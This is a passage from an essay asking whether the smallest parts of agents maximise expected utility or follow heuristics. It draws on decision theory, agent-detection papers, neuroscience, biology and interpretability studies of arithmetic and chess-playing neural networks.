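EU(reach) = p × 1 + q × (−10) = p − 10q

EU(stay) = 0

Reaching has the higher expected utility when p is greater than 10q, so if p is 0.8, the maximiser reaches whenever q is below 0.08. A reflex that follows the rule "reach if q is below 0.08" makes the same choices as long as p stays at 0.8, so no amount of watching will tell us which is which.

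Suppose we then cut the penalty for a spill from −10 to −1. At q = 0.1, reaching is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the maximiser reaches. The reflex still doesn't, because 0.1 is above its threshold of 0.08. With p at 0.8, the chance of a spill can't exceed 0.2, so reaching is worth at least 0.6 and the maximiser always reaches.

Changing the probabilities is a weaker test than changing the payoffs. If p drops to 0.5, the maximiser's cut-off moves to 0.05, while the reflex still reaches at q = 0.06 and loses 0.1 on average. This test exposes the reflex, but a slightly better rule, "reach if p is more than ten times q", makes the right choice for every p and q. Only a new penalty reveals the difference, because the number ten is fixed in the rule. If the rule also took the penalty as a cue, it would be doing the maximiser's calculation, and there would be no difference left to find in this small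 domain.

The same test works for Ngo's other example, the unit that recognises shapes. If missing an edge is as bad as seeing one that isn't there, a maximiser reports an edge whenever its probability is above 1/2. If a miss becomes four times as bad, the maximiser's threshold should fall to 1/5. A detector with a fixed threshold will keep reporting the same edges.

The experimenter has to look at the first few choices after the penalty changes, before any retraining. After a week of training under the new penalty, a reflex may learn a new cut-off by trial and error, and it would then match the maximiser again.

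The test also depends on whose payoffs have changed. Suppose we reduce the harm of a spill by emptying the cup. The person no longer minds if it falls over, but Ngo's unit has a utility of −10 for knocking over a cup, whatever is in it. If that number stays the same, the maximiser doesn't reach at q = 0.1, just as the reflex doesn't. So a unit may ignore the change because it is a heuristic, or because it is a maximiser whose utility function doesn't depend on what changed. The second explanation will be possible more often for units with narrower utility functions.

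To rule that explanation out, we have to change the unit's own utilities, for example through a signal from the rest of the agent that sets how much a spill matters. If no such signal exists, the −10 is as fixed as the reflex's 0.08, and we learn nothing about how the unit responds to payoffs by calling it a maximiser. We might still learn something by keeping its utilities the same and changing what its actions do.

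### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper turns this definition into an algorithm that looks for agents in data, rather than assuming in advance which parts of the system make decisions, as causal models of AI systems often do.

To apply their idea to the cup, we have to recognise that a real reflex responds to a cue, such as how much the hand wobbles, rather than to q itself. Suppose a certain wobble has always meant a 10 per cent chance of a spill, and someone then fits the cup with a heavy base, so that the same wobble means 2 per cent. A maximiser that knows about the base reaches, because with the old penalty of −10 the reach is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The reflex responds to the wobble as before and doesn't reach. This test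 works even if nothing can change the unit's utilities, but the unit must be able to find out about the base.

Whether a unit counts as an agent can depend on how long we give it to adapt. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, note that the definition in *Discovering Agents* takes into account the process that created a system. A reflex that practice retunes adapts its policy, and so looks like an agent, if we count practice as part of the unit, but not if we freeze the reflex as it is today. We therefore have to decide whether the learning process is part of the unit before we can run the test.

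A heuristic could pass any one of these tests by luck, because its fixed response may happen to suit the new situation, but passing all of them is much harder. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, an observer can reconstruct the relevant causal structure and probabilities from the agent's choices alone, provided that the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local changes to the environment. The proof varies the proportions of such a mixture until the best decision switches, and recovers a probability from the switching point. We could do the same with the cup. If the maximiser stops reaching at q = 0.08, and we know that a spill is ten times as bad as a success is good, then p must be 0.8.

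The theorem limits how simple a fully adaptable unit can be. If a unit makes the best choice however we alter its surroundings, its responses contain as much information as a causal model of those surroundings, whether it stores a model or an enormous list of rules. But the theorem requires optimal choices across a wide range of changes. A unit that exists for one second in one kind of situation may face only a few of those changes, and a short rule can cover them.

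### Comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

Sometimes an observer can't intervene on the system and has only a record of what it did. Shah's recipe produces a utility function that fits any such record, but that function only restates the record. A utility function is informative if it is shorter than a list of the actions it explains.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build a test on this idea. They treat a device as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. They describe an agent by its goal, from which the observer works out the best actions, allowing for some proportion of mistakes. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description and then applies Bayes' rule:

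P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all agent descriptions, and D is the same average over all device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows over 100 trillion different rules. Described as an agent, it could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each description's probability. A lower value means a better fit, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

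| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, but only at 92 per cent |

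The straight run to the magenta balloon gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. A unit that takes the slow route to the blue balloon is a poor maximiser but still counts as one, because the balloon is so hard to reach that getting there by accident would be very unlikely. When movement is random, both descriptions fit badly, and the test can only show which fits less badly.

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away towards the green one. An observer who allowed only one goal per agent would have called it a device, because the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description 64.5, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description's score fell to 30.3. A group of subagents that take turns in control might similarly look like a device to an observer who assumes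 a single fixed utility function.

A unit can work as a heuristic and still be best described as a maximiser, so we can't use the test to learn what goes on inside it. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Without any search through future moves, this network maps a position straight to a move, so it fits the definition of a heuristic. But describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, so the network counts as an agent by this test.

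In simple cases, a unit can be described equally well as a maximiser or a heuristic. Orseau and colleagues use Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can be described in about as many words as a device that heats when the temperature is too low or as an agent that wants the temperature to be right. The unit that picks up a cup is similar. At p = 0.8, the reflex needs one number, 0.08. A utility function over three outcomes also needs only one, the −10, because the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. This count gives some support to Ngo's view that the distinction between heuristics and planners is less clear in simple domains. In a domain with hundreds of situations, the rule would need many more entries, while the utility function might stay the same length.

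The result also depends on the observer's prior. If the observer weighs descriptions by program length alone and ignores computing time, one of the possible devices is an interpreter that reads a goal and works out the best actions. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that interpreter, which is fixed however capable the agent is. A penalty for computing time avoids this, but Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the agent's planning. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of an agent's goal twice. Because observers have to choose the penalty, two careful observers can disagree about a borderline unit without either making a mistake.

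### Looking for beliefs inside the unit

If we know how a unit works internally, we can test more than how well a model fits its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo check whether the unit's internal states could consistently stand for beliefs. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type of problem in which the world has a hidden state that changes over time, the agent receives signals about that state, and each action earns a reward that depends on it.

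Their procedure begins with a machine that has internal states, inputs and outputs. The observer proposes a POMDP and a map that assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the POMDP's hidden states. This interpretation must satisfy two conditions. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, that state must represent exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives after that input. The machine's output in every state must also be the best action given the beliefs that state represents.

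The paper's example uses a problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which a fixed formula changes after each input. The machine gives output 1 if m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. On the proposed interpretation, m is the probability that the hidden state is state 1.

We can check one step by hand. Suppose m is 0, which represents certainty that the hidden state is 2, and the machine gives output 1. In Sondik's problem, this action leaves the hidden state equally likely to be 1 or 2. The next input is a signal that appears 20 per cent of the time in state 1 and 60 per cent in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 should now be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's formula does move m from 0 to this value. Sondik had already shown that the cut-off at 0.1188 is optimal.

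This machine contains a dial and a threshold, much like the reflex that reaches for a cup. It computes no expected utilities and never observes the rewards, yet it always acts as an ideal Bayesian with those beliefs and rewards would. It differs from the reflex in that, between decisions, its dial must move according to Bayes' rule after every input that the interpretation allows.

Biehl and Virgo's conditions concern only consistency, so a machine can meet them even if its model of the world is completely wrong. The conditions also require exact Bayesian updating, so a unit that only approximates Bayes' rule, as any real neuron or network probably would, doesn't qualify. Biehl and Virgo also assume that we know the machine's internal dynamics, which they admit is a strong assumption. They adopted these restrictions for precision and say they don't consider them especially realistic for living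 organisms.

A variant of Shah's recipe shows that every machine whose next state follows with certainty from its current state and input solves some POMDP. We define the hidden state of the world as a copy of the machine's own state, and set the reward to 1 for the output the machine actually gives in that state and 0 for any other. The machine's "beliefs" about the hidden state are then always certain and correct, and its outputs are always optimal. The test is therefore informative only if we name the problem before checking whether the unit solves it, as we do when we write down p, q and the three outcomes for the cup.

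Later work in the same research programme relies less on knowledge of a system's internals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) concerns the attribution of goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only a system's outward behaviour. This approach can be used on units whose workings are unknown, but it gives a planner and a giant table of responses the same interpretation if they would behave identically in all circumstances.

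### A difference of degree

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives each system a score, whereas the earlier tests mostly sort systems into two classes. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares a system with imaginary choosers that favour options with higher expected utility but are otherwise as random as possible. It measures how much better the best-fitting chooser predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which is zero for any variable the system can't influence. The observer can exclude utility functions like Shah's by requiring utility to depend on things other than the system's own actions, such as where the cup ends up.

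Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had derived a rule for such imperfect choosers in *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013). They assume that an agent begins with default probabilities for its actions and that moving away from these defaults takes information processing, which is costly. An agent that maximises expected utility minus this cost chooses each action x with a probability proportional to

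prior(x) × exp(β × utility(x))

where β measures how cheaply the agent can process information. At β = 0 it can't afford to process any, so it acts on its defaults. As β grows, it comes closer and closer to always choosing the best option.

We can apply this to the cup at p = 0.8 and q = 0.04. With a penalty of −10, reaching is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and staying is worth 0. If the penalty rises to −30, reaching is worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. For equal default probabilities, the rule gives:

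| β | Chance of reaching when it is worth 0.4 | Chance of reaching when it is worth −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

An agent with β = 5 does better by reaching 88 per cent of the time than by always reaching. If it always reached, it would gain 0.4 minus about 0.14 for the information, leaving 0.26. At 88 per cent, it gains about 0.35 minus 0.07, leaving roughly 0.29.

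The default probabilities represent habit. If the unit's default is to reach only 10 per cent of the time, then with β = 5 it reaches 45 per cent of the time when reaching is worth 0.4, so it usually stays put although reaching is better. If its default chance of reaching is zero, it never reaches, whatever the payoff. The reflex from the cup example has all-or-nothing defaults that depend on the cue, so it always reaches when q is below 0.08 and never when q is above 0.08.

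An observer can make the payoff test graded by raising and lowering the stakes and measuring how far the unit's choices shift. A reflex's choices don't change, a maximiser's switch completely when the expected utilities are equal, and those of units in between shift by an amount from which the observer can work out β. The observer has to fix the scale of utility first, because a unit with β = 5 and utilities of 0.4 and 0 behaves exactly like one with β = 10 and utilities of 0.2 and 0.

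The goal-directedness score behaves similarly. Suppose the two penalties occur equally often. A unit with β = 5 scores about 0.47 bits per choice, out of a maximum of 1. A unit that always reaches gets zero, because its choices don't depend on the penalty. But if we had tested it only with the lower penalty, where reaching is the right choice, it would have scored the full bit. A high score on a narrow range of payoffs is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a maximiser.

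Experiments with the score have so far been small. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* applies it to various policies in simple simulated environments, and suggests letting the utility function depend on a neural network's hidden states in future work. That could show whether part of the network pursues a goal that isn't obvious from its outputs.

If Ortega and Braun's rule is roughly right for terminal units, Wyeth's two kinds of base case are opposite ends of one scale. Units might then fall at very different points on it, even within the same agent. But the rule describes only what a unit chooses. A unit could follow the rule's probabilities because it weighs benefits against drawbacks, or because it is a maximiser whose mechanism is noisy.

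### The best program may be a heuristic

Ortega and Braun put the cost of thinking into each decision. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian put it into the design of the whole program. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) they separate four things that people have meant by rationality:

- Perfect rationality: at every instant, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
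- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.
- Metalevel rationality: the agent also chooses the best sequence of computations for each decision. That choice takes time too, and is often harder than the original problem.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best on its hardware and in its environment.

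For bounded optimality, one has to find

the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in environment E. Russell and Subramanian prove that one can construct such programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility.

The cup example shows why the best program may compute no expected utilities. Suppose the unit has one second to pick up the cup, and working out p − 10q takes half of it, which cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3. At q = 0.02, the reflex reaches immediately and averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the calculating unit averages 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. At q = 0.05, the reflex averages 0.3, while the calculating unit finds that reaching has negative expected utility, so it stays put and gets zero. With the penalty fixed at −10, the reflex does better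 whenever q is below 0.08, and above that both stay put.

Changing the penalty can reverse this. If the penalty falls to −1 and q is 0.1, the reflex still stays put and earns nothing, while the calculating unit reaches and earns 0.2. Which program is better overall depends on how often the stakes change and how slow the calculation is. We should therefore expect reflexes where time is short and payoffs are stable, and something closer to a maximiser where payoffs change faster than training can keep up. Ngo's terminal units fit the conditions for reflexes quite well.

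On this account, expected utility applies to the process that selects the program. An engineer, or natural selection if it is efficient enough, compares programs by how well they do, and the winning program may just follow a rule. The same unit can therefore be both optimal and a crude heuristic. But a unit is boundedly optimal only if it runs the best program available to it. Nothing guarantees that evolution or training has found that program, and a unit's crudeness is not evidence that they have.

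### Heuristics and the strength of a prior

All of this concerns how a unit chooses, given its probabilities. A heuristic may also form its estimates by a rule that looks nothing like Bayes' rule. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied two such rules, tallying and take-the-best. Suppose we have to say which of two cities is larger, and our cues are whether each is a regional capital, has a university and has a team in the top football league. Tallying picks the city with more cues in its favour. Take-the-best starts with the most reliable cue and decides by the first one that differs between the cities, ignoring the rest.

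The usual alternative is linear regression, which estimates a separate weight for each cue from past cases. Gigerenzer's school holds that heuristics can predict better than regression. *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999) reports the school's comparison of regression with take-the-best on 20 real-world prediction problems. On the cases used for fitting, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, although take-the-best looked at fewer than three cues on average. With little data, regression fits its weights partly to accidents of the sample, an error that a rule with hardly anything to fit avoids. When data are scarce, then, a unit that ignores information may predict better than one that tries to use all of it.

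Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) gave these results a Bayesian explanation in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*. A Bayesian who does regression starts with a prior over the weights and updates it on the data. Suppose that, under the prior, each cue points in a known direction and its weight is probably small. If this prior is weak, the data determine the weights and the result is ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, the data matter less and the weights become more alike. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, every cue counts the same, and the Bayesian makes the same choices as someone who tallies. Parpart, Jones and Love derive take-the-best from a related family of models, whose prior suppresses the correlations between cues until each cue gets the weight it would have by itself.

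In Parpart and colleagues' simulations, priors of intermediate strength made the best predictions, beating both regression and the heuristics. The researchers conclude that ignoring information is never optimal in itself. They think that heuristics do well because their strong assumptions happen to be roughly true of the environment, and that a Bayesian who held the same assumptions a little less firmly would do better.

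A defender of heuristics can answer that somebody has to choose how strong the prior should be, and that choosing well takes either data or knowledge of the environment. Heuristics were supposed to help where both are scarce. Parpart and colleagues also deliberately ignore the cost of computation, which a unit with one second to act can't do. I think both sides can accept the mathematics and still disagree about whether a small unit could find and use the intermediate prior.

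More data would separate the two cases, just as changed payoffs separate a maximiser from a reflex. A Bayesian with a strong but finite prior at first weights the cues almost equally, but after enough examples learns that one of them matters more. A unit that tallies still gives every cue the same weight after a million examples, because no evidence can move an infinitely strong prior. A unit could pass either test and fail the other, since changed payoffs test whether it has a utility function that affects its choices, while a long run of new evidence tests whether it has probabilities that it updates.

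## Comparing organisms, brains and neural networks

Biologists and AI researchers rarely ask whether one part of a larger agent is a maximiser. They ask narrower questions, such as whether a neuron fires faster when an animal sees a better drink, and they hardly ever change a single part's payoffs to see how it responds. We can still learn something about the parts from their results, as long as we distinguish a part that maximises from one that follows a rule and from one that only carries a number for another part to use.

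### Competing interests within a person

The psychiatrist George Ainslie looked for parts just below the level of the person. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) he describes each of us as a population of interests that compete for control of one body. An interest, in his sense, is whatever set of habits and plans a particular kind of reward keeps alive, such as an interest in drinking or in staying sober. His main evidence is the way people and animals value delayed rewards. A consistent maximiser takes off the same percentage for every day of waiting. Ainslie argued that real choices follow a hyperbola instead:

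V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth at once, D is the delay, and k measures impatience.

Suppose a runner has a race on Sunday and an invitation to a party on Friday that would ruin her chances. The party is worth 60, the race is worth 100, and k is 1 per day:

| Day | Value of Friday's party | Value of Sunday's race | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60/5 = 12 | 100/7 ≈ 14.3 | The race |
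| Wednesday | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 | Neither |
| Friday | 60/1 = 60 | 100/3 ≈ 33.3 | The party |

On Monday she plans to stay in, but on Friday she goes out. If she instead discounted each reward by 20 per cent for each day of delay, she would value the race more than going out on both Monday (26.2 to 24.6) and Friday (64 to 60), so she would not change her mind.

According to Ainslie, a long-range interest can control a person on Monday and a short-range one can control her on Friday. The long-range interest can win by acting early, for example by having her promise to drive a friend to the airport at dawn on Saturday. Ainslie had already shown something similar in *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974). Ten pigeons could peck a key for a little food straight away, or hold back and get more food later. Most of them pecked on over 95 per cent of trials. He then added a key of another colour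 that came on earlier, and pecking it kept the tempting key from appearing. Three of the ten birds pecked the earlier key consistently, but only when doing so removed the temptation.

This is good evidence that the whole animal doesn't maximise one consistently discounted utility. It is weaker evidence about the animal's parts. We can describe each interest as a maximiser with bounded scope, such as one that cares only about the party, but a hyperbolic discount curve predicts the same reversal without assuming any interests. The three pigeons may simply have learned another heuristic, "peck the early key".

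Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, goes further in *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), arguing that insects fit the economist's idea of an agent better than whole people do. An insect's preferences are few and fairly fixed, whereas a woman's tastes at fifty may contradict those she had at twenty, partly because she has spent thirty years adjusting to other people. Over a lifetime, he thinks, a person is more like a country than an economic agent. He extends this reasoning to the brain in *Two Styles of Neuroeconomics* (2008), where he defends modelling its fairly self-contained parts with the economist's tools of constrained maximisation and market equilibrium.

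If Ross is right, the last units may be better maximisers than the people they belong to. His claim is about which model predicts behaviour, so it could be true even if insects ran entirely on reflexes. But insects don't always fit the model. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) gave bees artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. Adding a third, worse flower changed the bees' preferences between the first two, which shouldn't happen if each flower has a fixed utility.

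### Neurons and slime moulds

Dennett came to a view like Ross's late in his career. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* (2013), a conversation with the website Edge, he said he was trying to undo a mistake in his earlier account, which broke clever homunculi down into ones so simple that a machine could replace them. He now saw each neuron as a small, self-interested agent, descended from free-living cells that had to survive on their own, which the brain has to control and reward for its work.

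Dennett's evidence included an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, who joined two of a monkey's fingers so that they moved as one. The area of cortex that represented them separately shrank, and after he freed the fingers it soon returned to roughly its old size. Dennett takes this as a sign that neurons without work look for new work. But a simpler rule could explain the result just as well. Under this rule, a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends fire together and otherwise weakens. A neuron that follows it will come to respond to whatever input is available, without comparing jobs. The experiment did not vary what a neuron gains from each job, so it gives no reason to prefer a maximiser to a heuristic.

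Neurons can also adapt outside a brain. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, cites an experiment in which human brain cells connected to a computer learned to play the video game Pong with far less practice than a standard learning program needed. But the learner was a whole culture of cells, so we can't conclude that any one neuron has an aim.

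Recordings from single neurons provide more precise evidence. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three times as much to it as a drop of B, so we can put every offer on one scale. They recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Some fired according to the value of one of the offers, some according to the value of the option the monkey chose, and others according to which juice it chose. The value signals didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared or which way the monkey had to look.

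A neuron of this kind encodes an offer's value by firing faster for a better offer, but it doesn't choose between offers. The signals do affect the choice. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) biased monkeys' decisions in a predictable direction by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex with a weak current. This supports the view that some larger circuit compares values, and that circuit is a more plausible maximiser than any neuron in it. However, the signal is not a fixed utility. Padoa-Schioppa (2009) reported in *Range-Adapting Representation of Economic Value in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* that the neurons rescale their firing to the range of values on offer. Unless a later stage corrects for this, the same amount of juice will count for less when more valuable rewards are also on offer.

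An organism with no neurons can also make choices that depend on what else is on offer. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011), Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman studied the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell that creeps towards food and avoids light. When they offered it a dark patch with three units of oats and a lit patch with five, it chose each about equally often. When they added a dark patch with only one unit, it chose the three-unit patch more than three times as often as the lit one, although neither patch had changed.

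Latty and Beekman also found that the mould's choices between pairs were transitive, so an experimenter who offered it only two patches at a time could have taken it for a maximiser. The mould broke the principle that adding an option shouldn't reverse a preference between the others, which is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. A rule that counts clear victories would produce this pattern of choices. The three-unit patch has more food than the one-unit patch and is just as dark, whereas the lit patch has a drawback compared with either of them. A maximiser could behave this way if it learned something about the other two patches from the third, but a small amount of oats in the dark seems unlikely to reveal anything about the dangers of light. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence for a heuristic. Yet Bennett notes that the same species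 reliably finds the shortest path through a maze, so a rule that fails one test of rationality can give optimal results elsewhere.

### Colonies, organs and cells

Ngo has used animal cells as an example of subagents. Wyeth answers that animals have cells for a reason unrelated to agency. A cell takes in food and gets rid of waste through its surface, and a cell ten times as wide but the same shape has a tenth as much surface per unit of volume. Large animals therefore need many small cells. Computer engineers don't face this limit, and Wyeth points out that transistors aren't agents. He thinks agency in a computer first appears at the top level, when someone trains a language model on a whole cluster of machines, although he allows that the model may contain subagents.

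The geometry explains why cells are small, but it doesn't rule out their having aims. Wyeth's other example, the kidney, is a more direct problem for the idea that agents consist of agents at every level. A kidney stays in place and filters blood, so it seems less like an agent than a white blood cell, which can crawl after a bacterium, but that impression isn't a test. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other grows and takes over much of its work. This looks slightly like the pursuit of a goal, but it might only be each cell's fixed response to a heavier load.

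Some members of a Portuguese man o' war colony form the float, while others sting prey, digest it or reproduce, and none can survive alone. Casual observers mistake the colony for a jellyfish. Wyeth thinks the members of any sufficiently tight coalition become "gears of a larger machine", and that close cooperation among equals is not stable in biology.

The man o' war is a rather easy case for him. All its members bud from a single fertilised egg and share the same genes, so natural selection creates very little conflict between them. A honeybee colony is harder. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) found that other workers remove most of these eggs. The colony looks unified partly because its members stop one another from reproducing,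 which makes it closer to Ngo's coalition than to a set of gears.

Bennett offers a general reason why parts might keep some control. He holds that cells and tissues pursue goals at their own scale, and that organisms adapt efficiently because they leave many adjustments to these parts. He agrees with Wyeth about computers, where a processor removed from a cluster doesn't go on pursuing anything. In his model, each part has a set of policies it can follow, and the collective can follow only the policies that all its parts share. If one cell can follow policies 1, 2 and 3 and another can follow 2, 3 and 4, together they can follow 2 or 3. If a constraint from above then rules out 2 and 3 for the first cell, the two cells have no policy in common, and any part that can still function has to do so without the full group. Bennett compares this to cancer, but only as an analogy.

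Such parts influence what the whole does, as Wyeth requires of negotiators, but they needn't be maximisers, because the set of policies a cell can follow doesn't rank those policies. Bennett also proves that adaptability at one layer is limited by how many options the layer below leaves open. The proof relies on his own definition of adaptability, and he offers drone swarms and army units as aids to intuition rather than evidence.

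In his reply to Wyeth, Ngo skipped both the biological and the machine-learning examples because he thought his and Wyeth's intuitions about them differed too much to resolve in writing.

### Whether successful AI systems look like coalitions

Wyeth argues from machine learning that the best-performing systems don't look like coalitions. The top reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, are not ten separate agents glued together. Random forests, which combine the votes of many small decision trees, work well on some problems, but they have only one level of division, and the trees seem to him more like neurons than ideologies. He also thought that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks, weren't worth using.

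That last claim was already doubtful when he made it in 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one of the strongest openly available language models of its time, in which most layers contain 256 specialised experts and a router sends each piece of text to eight of them. But Wyeth could give up this example and keep his conclusion. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to improve the same predictions, and no expert has an objective of its own, so by his bargaining test they aren't subagents.

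A system's architecture shows only the divisions that its engineers designed. Training might produce others, which researchers look for by studying a network's activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input. They can switch units off, replace their activations with those from another input, or train a probe, a small separate program, to extract a piece of information from the activations.

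### Rules and algorithms in arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods to find out how four language models do simple arithmetic. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. If another neuron raises the score of every answer that ends in 8, the two together raise 158, 168 and 178 the most, and further neurons raise 158 above the other two. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

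About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 per cent of these neurons matched a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The loss was partial because other rules still supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes, it usually had enough relevant rules, but they gave the correct answer too little support.

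This is some of the clearest evidence for heuristics at the bottom of a capable system. Each neuron detects a pattern and adds to some scores, without comparing outcomes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later found that three Llama models use a common core of such neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and in Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication.

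The repairs are slightly less impressive than they sound, because the copied activations come from a run that reached the right answer and include layers where that answer can already be decoded with a simple probe. Copying them may supply the answer rather than fix the calculation. The shared neurons' roles also vary somewhat: on average, only 31 per cent received exactly the same classification in all three forms, although the classifications overlapped a good deal.

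Other researchers have found more orderly methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add them by a "Clock" algorithm. For example, on a dial with the digits 0 to 9 spaced 36 degrees apart, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which points to 5, the last digit of 15. Dials with other periods supply the rest of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for different digit positions in a wide range of models, and concludes that the models don't rely only on heuristics.

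*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), by contrast, attributes models' errors in adding several numbers to a heuristic. Models write an answer from left to right, but carries travel from right to left, so they look one digit ahead to guess whether there will be a carry. The problem arises even with two numbers, such as 147 and 255. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the tens carry only if the units do. The units do carry, which makes the answer 402, but looking only as far as the tens isn't enough to tell whether it starts with 3 or 4.

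These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different levels. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a crude rule, but it could also mark one position on a dial that many neurons form together. Nikankin and colleagues themselves count wave-like number features as part of what they found. Finding an algorithm doesn't amount to finding a maximiser, however. A circuit that adds by rotating a dial is more systematic than a bag of rules, but it has no payoffs and doesn't rank options.

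### Planning in game-playing networks

Games are better suited to the question because a player has to choose between moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They removed its search program and kept only the network that proposes moves. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that only matches patterns might learn that such sacrifices often work, whereas a network that looks ahead should contain information about the rook move before the knight moves.

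The researchers tested this on 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They altered each position slightly and copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original. When that square was the destination of the third move, h4 in the example, the odds of the correct first move fell enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to about 13 per cent. Most other squares had much less effect. A probe could also predict the third move's destination 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

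Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play and deliberately chose difficult positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but this depends heavily on the position.

Leela doesn't always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would make if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

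This looks like the kind of division Ngo has in mind. He argues that an agent with a clever plan needs another part that can't understand the plan but judges from experience that it will fail. In Leela, the final layer's caution helps on puzzles that the network solves. With enough external search, the full engine also finds the solutions the network misses, which fits Ngo's view that a sufficiently precise planner no longer needs such checks.

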